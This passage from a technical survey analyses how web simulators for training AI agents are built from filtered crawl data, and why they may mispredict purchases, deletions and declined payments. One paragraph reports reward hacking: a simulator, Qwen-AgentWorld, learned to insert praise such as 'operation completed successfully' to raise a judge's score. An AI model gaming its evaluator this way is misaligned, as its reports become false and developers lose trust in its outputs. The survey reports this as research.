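That first dataset comes from *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), and Ding and colleagues used it to train the DynaWeb simulators. An agent explores a website without a set task. Every four actions, a language model writes an instruction that the session so far might have been following. If a check then finds that the session fits the instruction, the program saves both as a demonstration and the agent continues. Otherwise the session ends.

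This method complicates counting because a single deletion can appear in the data more than once. For example, a 12-step session can produce three demonstrations, of four, eight and 12 steps, all beginning with the same four steps. A deletion at step three would then appear in all three.

Replacing recorded actions also creates a problem specific to simulators. Murty and colleagues replace the action at each step with one that better suits the new instruction. This is sensible for training an agent, which needs to learn what to do, but the next page still results from the original action. Suppose the explorer deleted a contract, and the replacement action is a click on the contract's title. A simulator trained on that pair would learn that clicking the title makes the contract disappear. Ding and colleagues filter out inconsistent transitions before training, which should catch some of these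 mismatches.

Murty and colleagues state that they prohibit logging in and submitting content on live sites. In the prompt they print, they tell the agent not to click buttons such as "Sign up" and "Sign in", but they include no rule against submitting content or paying. They do tell the agent to fill in dates on travel sites and click "Search", which is a harmless submission that the label check would correctly ignore. The sandbox prompt has none of these restrictions, and the researchers list posting on Reddit among the activities in their data.

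Ding and colleagues trained one simulator for live websites and another for WebArena. If they trained each simulator only on its own half of the data, as the names suggest, the one for live websites was trained on few destructive actions, if any. They report that 36% of the transitions in their evaluation replace the whole page, but this figure can't be used to count destructive transitions, because opening a news story also replaces the page and deleting a file may not.

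The random exploration by Gu and colleagues is much larger. Their program starts from web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and clicks, hovers, types and selects. Clicks make up 84.0% of the interactions and typing 6.9%. A language model supplies plausible queries for search boxes, but Gu and colleagues don't mention supplying names, addresses or card numbers for order forms, so purchases are very unlikely.

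Other destructive clicks are more plausible because the dataset is so big. If one click in 10,000 had a lasting effect, there would be about 265 examples. The researchers may have removed some of these when they filtered out "potentially harmful data", but they don't explain whether this means harmful content, harmful actions or both.

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained its simulator on sessions that its own agent recorded on live websites. The team ran the agent on 1,516 tasks, kept the sessions that an automatic judge marked as successful, trained both the agent and the simulator on them, and repeated the process with the improved agent. The number of tasks only roughly indicates the amount of data, since some attempts failed and the second round added sessions. Any destructive actions would have to come from the tasks, many of which the agent's language model wrote.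 The judge would probably discard sessions with declined cards, as in WebWorld's task runs.

Sandboxed websites are the most likely source of deletions and posts in these datasets, but sandbox data covers very few sites. Murty and colleagues used five, one of which is a map with nothing to delete. Gu and colleagues used a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. They describe the simulator of Chae, Kim and colleagues as similarly narrow, trained on a small amount of data from the sites where it would be used.

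Results for agents suggest that this narrowness matters. Murty and colleagues trained one agent only on their sandbox data and another only on their live data, then tested both on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. The sandbox agent completed 28.1% of the tasks and the live agent 35.2%. On WebArena, the sandbox agent did better, completing 16.3% compared with 9.5% for the live agent. Simulators may generalize differently from agents, but a few hundred deletions from one copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, are weak evidence of what "Delete" does in an online storage service.

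## What a model learns about actions it has never seen

If collectors never click "Place order", the dataset holds no evidence about what the button does, and training doesn't determine what the simulator predicts. If they click it but discard the recordings that end badly, the simulator learns to underestimate how often orders end badly, even if the dataset contains thousands of orders. Adding more data filtered the same way reinforces the error.

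Medical records can have the same problems. If a hospital never gave a drug to patients over 80, its files can't show how they would respond. If it gave the drug to everyone and then deleted the files of patients who died, it would have plenty of data on patients over 80, but their outcomes would look better than they were.

### The arithmetic of outcome filtering

Take one action on one kind of page. Let *p*(*o*) be the true probability of outcome *o*, and *k*(*o*) the chance that a recording with that outcome stays in the dataset. The outcome's share of the data is then

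$$q(o) = \frac{p(o)\,k(o)}{\sum_{o'} p(o')\,k(o')}.$$

Suppose 80% of clicks on "Place order" lead to a confirmation, 15% to a declined card and 5% to an out-of-stock notice. A filter that keeps every success and one in ten failures would reduce 100 recorded clicks to an average of 82, with 80 confirmations, 1.5 declined cards and 0.5 out-of-stock notices.

| Outcome | True share | One failure in ten kept | Only successes kept |
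|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 80% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Declined card | 15% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Out of stock | 5% | 0.6% | 0% |

Maximum likelihood training fits the simulator to the proportions of outcomes in its training data. An agent that practised in a simulator where 97.6% of orders succeed would see an order fail about once in 41 attempts, while the real failure rate is one in five.

If the filter keeps every outcome at the same rate, *k* cancels and the proportions stay correct, even in a tiny dataset. If collectors skip the action whatever its result, *k* is zero for every outcome and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Reweighting can partly reverse a known filter. Counting each surviving failure ten times restores the 80%, but no weight can restore an outcome that the filter removed completely.

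Many filters act on whole sessions, which distorts the data less obviously. Suppose half of the agents whose first card fails try a second card and succeed, and the filter keeps every session that ends in a purchase. Confirmations then make up 91.4% of first clicks in the kept sessions. Every retry in those sessions works, so the simulator also learns that a retry after a declined card always succeeds.

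The same formula appears in *Mismatched No More* (2021), which derives the best simulator for a particular agent-training objective. That simulator gives each sequence of events a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward. With a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else, this matches the "only successes" column. The simulator is deliberately optimistic because this may speed up learning, and the method adjusts the reward to avoid overestimating the agent's results. A web simulator trained only on successful runs is optimistic in the same way, but without the reward adjustment to correct for it.

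Discarding failures makes sense when training an agent by imitation, which may be why the practice has spread to simulators. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 recordings of failed attempts at a robot pushing task lowered an imitating agent's success rate from 15.1% to 13.6%. The same recordings raised the average success rate of agents trained inside a simulator from 17.3% to 18.5%, a small gain given how much the runs varied. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed WebArena runs because even a failed run correctly shows what each action led to.

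WebWorld's rule removes steps with no visible change, so it is also an outcome filter, with *k* = 0 for an unchanged page. Suppose that out of 100 clicks on "Delete", 70 remove the file, 10 bring up an error message, 15 do nothing visible because the user lacks permission, and 5 do nothing visible because the connection failed. The rule removes the last 20 clicks, so successful deletions make up 87.5% of the remaining data. If it removed only the 5 clicks with failed connections, successful deletions would make up 73.7%.

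### What fills an unconstrained prediction

When an action is missing altogether, the simulator still predicts something. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show how little the training loss may constrain that prediction. Suppose the data contains only one action *π*(*x*) for each situation *x*. For any model *f*(*x*, *a*) that uses the action, there is a model that ignores it,

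$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

with exactly the same loss, because the two agree on every recorded step. If a crawler always clicks "Edit address" at checkout, a simulator that shows the address form after any click at all fits the data perfectly.

If the training data includes two recordings from the same page with different actions and opposite outcomes, a model can't fit both while ignoring the action. The best it can do is give each outcome a probability of 50%, for a total loss on the pair of at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while a model that uses the action can get close to zero. These proofs concern a simplified yes-or-no outcome, and they show that a model could ignore the action without such pairs, not that a trained network will.

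Some networks come close to ignoring the action. Xu and colleagues tested a released robot model that predicts how likely a sequence of actions is to succeed. On one set of tasks, it gave an average score of 0.603 to sequences that worked and 0.601 to altered versions that failed. Failures made up 300 of the 2,000 recordings in the official training data, so including some failures wasn't enough to prevent this. On another set of tasks, the model gave low scores to nearly everything, including 99.7% of the successful sequences. A model that ignores the action therefore predicts whatever outcome the situation suggests, which isn't always success.

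In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) link this kind of error to sparse data. Their model predicts video frames for simulated control tasks. To test whether it uses the actions, they swapped actions between recordings and checked whether its predictions got worse. They also fine-tuned it on ten new tasks, with 50 recordings per task, and varied how the actions in those recordings were chosen. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well a planner performed with each version of the model.

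| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No action taken | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed unreliable | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Fine-tuning on recordings of inactivity made the predicted images much sharper but the planner worse than with no fine-tuning. Each score rests on three attempts per task, so small differences mean little, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models. Still, a web simulator trained on thousands of checkout pages where no order was placed could similarly learn to draw a convincing checkout page without learning what the button does.

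A trained network usually predicts the effect of an action it has never seen from the effects of similar actions. "Delete" beside a contract resembles "Remove" beside a lamp in a shopping basket, so the model may predict that the row will disappear and perhaps that an "Undo" link will appear. That's a good guess for a storage service with a trash folder, but a bad one for a service that deletes files permanently. "Place order" resembles "Continue", which nearly always leads to the next page, so the model may predict the same result.

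It is hard to predict which similarities will help. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their robot model on all but one of several kinds of failure, then tested it on the one left out. When that was dropping an object too early, the share of those failures that the model scored as likely successes still fell from 51.6% to 22.6% after fine-tuning, but the share rose from 57.6% to 69.7% when it was a tilted wrist. Each test used only about 30 failures.

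Fine-tuning may also shape the guess indirectly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's answers to questions outside its knowledge tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If unfamiliar buttons in a crawl nearly always led to a working page, a simulator fine-tuned on that crawl might predict one for an unfamiliar order button too. This is an extrapolation, since the paper studies factual text.

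### Can pretraining text replace recordings?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about purchases before they are trained on any transitions. Help pages explain what a customer sees when a bank refuses a card. The source code of shop software contains the message for each payment error, and people paste receipts into forums. Many shops run the same open-source software, so a model trained on its templates could predict the order page of a shop that no crawler has visited.

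Results on the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues built for WebWorld support this optimistic view, but they are weak evidence about orders and deletions. An automatic judge scores whether a predicted page correctly reflects the action. Claude Opus 4.1, working only from a prompt, scored 71.3%, and the largest WebWorld model scored 71.0%. Xiao and colleagues made the test data with the same pipeline as the training data, so the test data should have the same gaps.

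*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models in text environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. It counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
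| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

A small model with recordings beat a much larger one without them in every environment, but the gap partly reflects format. Three examples are too few to teach the rules of a science laboratory, so much of the jump from 56.8% to 73.1% probably came from learning the wording of the environment's responses. Newer models would also do better. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the middle position that text gives a model implicit knowledge of the world and training on recorded interactions improves its predictions of what actions do.

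The best reason for doubt is that what gets written also depends on the outcome. A receipt exists only if the payment went through, and hardly anyone starts a forum thread to report that an order arrived as expected. A model can therefore learn from text what kinds of page can follow "Place order", but text is a poor guide to how often each appears. Nor can a model learn from text whether a particular storage service asks for confirmation before deleting a file, unless someone has written about that service.

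Fine-tuning on filtered data may also erase what a model learned in pretraining. A language model might start with a reasonable estimate that a card has a 10% chance of being declined. Training it on the recordings with 97.6% confirmations would push that estimate below 2% and make the simulator worse than the same model with only a prompt.

Evidence from robotics is mixed. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model showed a successful lift. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that pretrained robot simulators barely outperform a static prediction when a grasp fails. By contrast, the simulator in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target, after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone.

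That last result is encouraging, but it may not transfer to checkout. A robot that stops short moves differently from one that succeeds, so a model that has learned how arms and objects move can predict the outcome. At checkout, the same click can lead to a confirmation or a declined card, so a model can't predict which from what it has learned about clicks.

### Coverage and overlap

The theory of learning from fixed data comes mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from old recordings and can't try anything new. Its central requirement is coverage: the recordings must include the situations and actions that the new agent will encounter. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a general inequality that applies to a simulator's errors:

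$$\text{error}_{\text{agent}} \le C \cdot \text{error}_{\text{data}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{agent}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Here *d*(*s*, *a*) is the share of steps that take action *a* on page *s*, either in the agent's practice or in the distribution behind the data. Suppose the simulator is wrong on 2% of steps like those in its data. If no combination of page and action is more than ten times as common in the agent's practice as in that distribution, *C* is at most 10 and the simulator is wrong on at most 20% of the agent's steps. If "Place order" makes up one step in a thousand for the agent but one in a million in the data, *C* is at least 1,000 and the limit is above 100%, which is too high to be useful. If the data has no orders, *C* is infinite.

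This is a worst case, and the real error may be far smaller. But averages can also make a simulator look better than it is. A simulator that gets every order wrong and everything else right is wrong on only 0.1% of the agent's steps.

Causal inference has a similar requirement, called overlap or positivity. For every kind of patient in a study, each treatment under comparison must have had some chance of being given. For a web dataset, this means

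$$P_{\text{data}}(a \mid s) > 0$$

for every page *s* and action *a* that the simulator will have to handle. Researchers can correct for rare actions by giving each recording a weight of 1/*P*(*a* | *s*), so an action that collectors chose one time in 500 counts 500 times. A ban on payments sets the probability to zero, and the weight doesn't exist. Overlap concerns only the choice of action, however. A dataset could satisfy it on every page and still contain 97.6% confirmations because of what someone deleted afterwards.

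Jiang and Xie also describe weaker kinds of coverage, which are closer to how people hope language models generalize. If the quantity to be learned is a weighted sum of known features, the data needs to cover only those features, not every combination of page and action. Newsletter sign-ups might then cover "submits a form", and product pages might cover "shows a price", but neither covers "charges a card". Nobody has a list of the relevant features for a neural network, so this condition can't be checked in practice.

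### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

When a simulator's training data has gaps, the simulator may wrongly reward an unfamiliar action, and training an agent in it then makes the agent more likely to take that action. Two methods from 2020 address this by discouraging unfamiliar actions.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides pairs of situation and action into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the simulator's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a set distance of the true ones. Any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which carries a large penalty and which the agent can't leave. An agent's score in this altered simulator is approximately a lower bound on its score in the real environment. The simulator's original prediction for an unknown pair may still be accurate, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed.

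Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty instead:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *u* estimates the simulator's error and *λ* sets the degree of caution. If a purchase earns 1, *u* is 0.4 and *λ* is 2, the agent receives 0.2. It can therefore take a few uncertain steps if the gain is large enough. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent should sometimes leave familiar territory, because the recorded behaviour may be poor or the new task may differ from the old ones.

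*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) supports this caution with a proof that, in a class of simplified problems, a pessimistic method does essentially as well as the dataset allows. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a MOPO-style penalty helps train controllers for real robots.

The coverage requirement and the filtering formula apply to language models unchanged, since neither depends on the type of model. The estimate of uncertainty is harder to transfer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that *u* should measure only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, not real randomness. MOPO-style methods typically train several models and measure how much they disagree. Two language models can appear to disagree because they word the same confirmation page differently. They can also agree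 only because both started from the same pretrained model and inherited the same guess.

Pessimism can guard against missing actions, but it offers little protection against outcomes that were filtered out of the data. Models trained on thousands of orders, 97.6% of them confirmed, will all confidently predict a confirmation, so the penalty will be small where the data is misleading.

A drawback of HALT is that an agent trained with it at every checkout learns to stop before buying anything, much as Microsoft's Fara-7B stops at a critical point. This is sensible if the agent should hand over to its user, but useless if it is supposed to complete the purchase itself.

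### Experiments with text simulators

Li and colleagues also tested coverage directly. They recorded 40,000 GPT-4o sessions for each of the three text games and 70,000 for WebShop, keeping successes and failures in their original proportions. Other agents then carried out tasks inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start.

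The ratio averaged 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. For GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, it was 0.70 and 0.16. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak agents taking actions that GPT-4o rarely took. Unfamiliar actions don't fully explain the low ratios, though, because GPT-4o's own ratio in WebShop was only 0.56. Invented search results caused much of the problem, and supplying real ones raised GPT-4o's ratio to nearly 1.

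Another SciWorld experiment compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions with one trained on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. The table gives averages for four other agents, which contributed no training data.

| Measure | GPT-4o sessions only | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Success inside the simulator | 25.9% | 43.5% |
| Success when replayed in SciWorld | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| Consistency ratio | 0.83 | 0.91 |

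These agents succeed 37.2% of the time when working directly in SciWorld. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial, but the results are mixed. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The replay success rate barely changed. The simulator trained on data from one agent underestimated success, while the one trained on data from four overestimated it, so broader data did not prevent overestimation.

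The later dataset in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) goes further in this direction, drawing each session from one of twelve models. But variety among agents can't supply the missing purchases if every agent obeys a ban on payments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model recovers the world's structure only "to the extent that its data force it to", and gives the example of a model trained on enough random games of Othello. Those games include every kind of move, but random clicking on the web almost never completes an order.

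In WebShop, a simulator can learn from both good and bad results of an irreversible action. Checking out ends the session, and GPT-4o buys the right product only 29.4% of the time, so the training data probably contains many failed purchases. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 17.7% to 29.4%. All seven agents improved, although 50 checks often helped less than ten. Li and colleagues didn't compare this simulator with one trained only on successes, so we don't know how much the failed purchases contributed. A failed checkout in WebShop means that the agent bought the wrong product, so the experiment didn't test whether the simulator could predict other failures, such as a declined card.

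## What simulators predict for purchases, deletions and payments

No published study appears to have compared a crawl-trained simulator's predictions for purchases, deletions or payments with what the real sites did. The available evidence is indirect and comes from work on WebWorld that doesn't single out destructive actions, and from work on consequential actions that doesn't involve crawl-trained simulators.

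*AdvSim2Real*, which trains a small agent inside WebWorld-14B, comes closest to a direct comparison between the simulator and a real browser, though only as a by-product. The researchers wrote 150 form-filling tasks and ran the agent on them in both. Each form has two fields that must stay unchanged and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that the agent must not press.

| Agent | Tasks completed in WebWorld-14B | Tasks completed in a real browser |
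|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 25.56% |
| After the first stage of training | 79.33% | 44.44% |

The 49-point gap in the top row could reflect differences in scoring as well as errors by the simulator. In the simulator, a language model judges whether the agent completed the task, while in the browser a program checks every submitted value. If the language model overlooked one changed field, there would be a gap even if the simulator were perfect. Running the program on the simulator's final page too would have helped separate the two causes. The researchers also made the forms themselves, and none of the forms is used to buy or delete anything.

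### Optimism in WebWorld

Xiao and colleagues describe WebWorld's bias in two short passages. They call it sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, and write that the simulated outcomes "cater to the agent's action". They warn that this may hinder the training of robust agents. They give no rate, example or breakdown by type of action, so the overly optimistic outcomes could be payments that go through when the card should be declined, or search results that are more relevant than a real site would return.

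Outcome filtering would produce such a bias, and WebWorld's task runs are all successful. *MiraBench* attributes a similar bias in robot simulators to training data in which most attempts succeed. But nobody has tested this explanation for WebWorld. Its training data also includes a lot of ordinary chat, which may contribute to the bias by teaching the model to be agreeable.

The Qwen team found another source of optimism in its later simulator, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which it trained partly by reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring each prediction. The simulator learned to raise its score by writing praise into the predicted response, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". On a checkout page, that sentence would be a false confirmation. In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check the prediction, and gave no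 credit for praise where the judge expects an exact match. WebWorld's training did not include this kind of reinforcement learning, so this can't explain its optimism.

Qwen-AgentWorld's training data also leaves out browser steps with no effective change and sessions disrupted by HTTP errors. The team says unchanged pages would teach the simulator to copy the previous page whatever the agent does. That is a real risk, but this filter, like WebWorld's, leaves few examples of failed clicks in the training data.

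### Why WebWorld-Bench cannot show the gap

Xiao and colleagues test WebWorld on their own benchmark, WebWorld-Bench, which has nine categories. Four cover long sessions, large page changes, small changes such as opening a dropdown, and work across several tabs. Another four use different page formats, and in the last, the model describes the change in plain language.

GPT-4o scores each prediction in two ways. For factuality, it compares the prediction with the real next page and gives 1, 0.7, 0.4 or 0, depending on how well the prediction shows the action's main effect. For the Web Turing score, it compares the real and predicted pages without labels and picks the more believable one. A score of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The largest model, WebWorld-32B, averages 71.0% on factuality, with 77.0% in long sessions but only 38.5% on plain-language descriptions. GPT-4o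 picked pages from the smallest model, WebWorld-8B, over the real ones in 42.2% of the believability comparisons.

Because the test shares its collection pipeline with the training data, these scores reveal very little about orders and deletions. If destructive actions make up a share *w* of the test, the overall score is

$$S = (1-w)\,S_{\text{other}} + w\,S_{\text{destructive}}.$$

When *w* is zero, the last term disappears, so a simulator could score 71.0% whether it gets every order right or every order wrong. If the test data also went through the filter on unchanged pages, a simulator loses no points for never predicting "nothing happened".

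A few destructive actions may have been included, but they couldn't be identified from the categories, which group changes by size and would put a deleted contract with opened dropdowns. Ding and colleagues split their evaluation of DynaWeb in much the same way, reporting a 97% match on local changes and an average of 3.4 out of 4 on full-page changes. They give no separate figure for destructive actions.

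Another problem is that the factuality judge is instructed to identify the action's "intended main effect" and check whether the prediction shows it. The intended effect of "Place order" is an order, so if the bank declined the card, a judge that followed this instruction literally would reward a false confirmation and mark down a correct prediction of the refusal. The judge also sees the real page, so it would probably detect the refusal despite the instruction. It is also instructed to ignore minor differences in content, which might include an order total of $84 instead of $48.

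The believability score is even less useful here, because a false confirmation can look exactly like a real one. The judge's instructions describe a believable page as a "logical and complete consequence of the action", which fits a confirmation better than an error message.

AgentWorldBench, the test for Qwen-AgentWorld, avoids some of these problems. Its tasks come from different sources than the training data, and the judge compares each prediction with the real response on five dimensions, including factual accuracy. Web pages are hard to predict, with a best score of 54.7 out of 100, from Claude Opus 4.8, and 51.0 for the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model. But only about 200 of the 2,170 test items are web pages, and the results are grouped by environment, such as web or terminal. Even if one web item in 50 were a purchase or deletion, the test would include only about four.

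### Plausible answers and wrong records

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of risky web actions that includes unauthorised payments, subscriptions and changes to records. Human raters rated 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models as plausible.

A plausible prediction can leave out the fact that matters. In one example, an agent is about to install a software update, and the model predicts that the installation will succeed. This may well be true, but the prediction omits that the update comes from an unverified source. Similarly, "The shop accepts your order" could be correct but omit that the button starts a monthly subscription. Hu and colleagues wrote the reference outcomes themselves instead of recording them on real sites, so the 86.1% does not measure how often the predictions would come true.

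*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did check predictions against real results, though for software tools instead of websites. It gave seven leading models a small application's complete stored data, a command and the code that carries it out. Each model had to predict the response and every resulting change to the data. *EnvSimBench* then compared the predicted data with the result of running the code.

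| What the command really did | Test items | Resulting data entirely correct, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and changed nothing | 20 | 100% |
| Succeeded and changed nothing | 80 | 99–100% |
| Made 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22–50% |
| Made 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| Made 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4–28% |

The drop is large, but the scoring exaggerates it because a single wrong value fails the whole item, and some values, such as the exact time of an update, are impossible to predict without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Still, they often missed side effects of a command, and when there were five or more changes, many predicted none.

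On commands with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right response text in 50% to 64% of the cases where they predicted the data wrongly. An agent reading that text would have no sign of the error.

An order typically creates an order record, lowers the stock, records a payment and empties the basket, while a deletion may change only one or two records. Orders should therefore be harder to simulate than deletions, even for a model whose training data includes both. The models correctly left the data unchanged whenever a command failed, but they could read the rule and the data that caused the failure, which a simulator at a checkout page usually can't.

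### Judging risk without predicting the page

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested whether language models can judge the consequences of an action on a real website before an agent takes it. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each of 193 sites looking for actions that change something. They labelled 4,939 actions in all:

- **SAFE** actions have only trivial effects, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
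- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible effects, such as deleting an account or sending an email.

Without training on this data, none of the models reached an average accuracy of 60% across the four test sets. OpenAI's o3 identified between 26% and 51% of the HIGH actions, depending on the test set and on whether it was given a screenshot or text. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, identified between 56% and 80%. Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's share from about 20% to between 67% and 90%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better without fine-tuning.

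Rating an action's risk is a different task from predicting the next page. "Place order" carries the same risk label whether the bank accepts or declines the card, so a model can rate the action correctly without being able to predict how often each happens. A simulator could also correctly predict that a deleted contract will disappear, and a model given that prediction could still underrate the loss.

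One of the errors is relevant to simulators, though. Models rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH because it sounded like a purchase, but clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. A simulator that made the same mistake would show an order number too early. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better web world models could help, but those models would first need to learn which clicks place an order.

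WebGuard can't be used to test simulators because its labels don't include the page that followed each action. To avoid harm, annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise label it. Many HIGH labels are therefore probably well-informed human predictions too.

### Failures in simulated desktops

*AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026) gives the most detailed list of simulator errors. Its language model plans a series of actions and describes what each should change on the screen. An image generator then edits the current screenshot to match. A Gemini model compared the screenshots before and after each action and found an inconsistency in 1,293 of 42,526 desktop steps (3.04%). The rate fell to 2.08% after the team excluded steps where the action itself was invalid or aimed at the wrong place.

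The team describes four kinds of failure:

- **The change runs ahead of the action.** The agent types some text, and the next screenshot already shows a finished flyer or formatted table, skipping the formatting steps.
- **The effect is missing or wrong.** A drag leaves the screen as it was, or a click fails to switch the intended control.
- **Specific content changes.** A command, name or number turns into a different one that looks equally plausible.
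- **Unrelated content changes.** In one case, a shortcut for moving the cursor also removed and rearranged program code.

The first failure is the most worrying for purchases and deletions, because these often include a step meant only to let the user stop. A simulator that jumps to the finished task would skip the "Delete this file?" dialog, and an agent trained on such predictions would never learn that it can still cancel at that point.

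The overall error rates, however, are weak evidence of how well web simulators predict outcomes. The planner had already specified each result, so the audit mostly measured whether the image generator drew it correctly, whereas a web simulator has to predict the result itself. If the planner had specified a confirmation where a real bank would have declined the card, the checker would probably have approved the screenshot. Clicks failed in only 0.67% of the filtered steps, compared with 6.35% for typing, but the low figure for clicks has the same limitation.

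### Possible errors for the lamp and the contract

None of these studies examined how a web simulator responds to a purchase like the lamp order or a deletion like that of the contract. The table lists errors that are plausible given the evidence.

| Error | "Place order" for the lamp | "Delete" beside the contract | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation | An order number appears although the bank declined the card | The contract disappears although the user may not delete it | Inferred from the general optimism that Xiao and colleagues report |
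| Nothing happens | The checkout page stays the same although the order went through | The contract stays in the list although the server deleted it | Observed for desktop clicks in *AutoGUIWorld* and software tools in *EnvSimBench*; inferred for websites |
| Skipped confirmation dialog | An order number appears before the bank's security check | The contract disappears without the question "Delete this file?" | Inferred; *AutoGUIWorld* observed skipped steps after typing |
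| Missing refusal | A hundred simulated orders include no declined card | A hundred simulated deletions include no permission error | Inferred from outcome filtering |
| Right page, wrong amounts | The confirmation shows $84 instead of $48 | The file list shows the wrong amount of free space | Observed for names and numbers in *AutoGUIWorld*; inferred for websites |

False confirmations and missing refusals are related but require different tests. If the checkout page gives no hint that the card will fail, even an excellent simulator will sometimes wrongly predict a confirmation. A missing refusal is an error in how often the simulator predicts each outcome, so detecting it requires drawing many predictions from the same page.

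WebWorld reports that its simulator is optimistic, and the training data favours success, so false confirmations and missing refusals seem the most likely errors. The simulator seems less likely to predict wrongly that nothing happens, because the filter removed unchanged pages from the training data.

### A test that would settle the question

The missing comparison would take fairly little work. Researchers need a few shops and storage services that they control, so they can place real orders that change the site's database, delete files, record the resulting pages and reset everything. They can then have WebWorld predict each page and compare the prediction with the recorded page.

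The comparison needs harmless actions that change the page in nearly the same way as the destructive ones. Deleting a contract removes a row from a list, and so does applying a filter that hides it. Placing an order loads a page with an order number, and so does opening an old order. If WebWorld handles filters well and deletions badly, the size of the visible change can't explain the difference.

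The test also needs actions that change the server's data but are easy to undo, such as moving a file to another folder or adding a lamp to the basket. Results from EnvSimBench suggest that any change to stored data may be hard to predict. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake that general difficulty for the effect of missing purchases and deletions.

About 90 harmless and 90 destructive actions would be enough for a first answer. If WebWorld's true accuracy were 75% on harmless actions and 55% on destructive ones, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. The actions should come from many sites, since 90 deletions in one storage service would mostly measure the simulator's accuracy on that service.

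Some of the orders and deletions should fail for reasons visible on the page, such as an expired card or a "view only" label. A good simulator should predict these refusals. For failures with a hidden cause, researchers would set a known refusal rate, draw 100 predictions from the same page and count the refusals. If the true rate is 20% and WebWorld predicts only two refusals in the 100 draws, sampling error can't explain the difference. The simulator would need a way to estimate the rate, though, such as earlier orders in its context.

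Simple rules should do most of the scoring. They can check whether the predicted page has an order number, whether the contract is still listed, whether a dialog appeared and whether the total is right. This avoids asking a judge about the action's intended effect.

Running the same test on the Qwen3 model that WebWorld started from, with a few examples of the page format, would help identify the cause. If Qwen3 predicts more of the refusals than WebWorld does, training on the crawled data probably made the simulator worse at predicting them. If both models predict the results of destructive actions well, the text used in pretraining may already make up for much of what the crawled data lacks. The test sites should be newly written, because a model may have seen the source code of popular open-source shops in pretraining and would then score higher on them than on unfamiliar sites.

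## Consequences that the page does not show

A recording of someone deleting a contract may contain only the file list with the contract in it, the click on "Delete" and the list without the contract. A simulator trained on this transition can learn that the row disappears. But the deletion took place in the site's database, and many of its consequences appear on other pages. A search for the contract's name finds nothing, and the link the owner sent to a colleague stops working. An agent may not open these pages until ten steps later.

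A simulator can therefore correctly predict the page that appears after the click but fail to delete the file. If the agent later searches for the contract and the simulator still lists it, the agent learns that deleting a file has no lasting effect.

### One page, two correct answers

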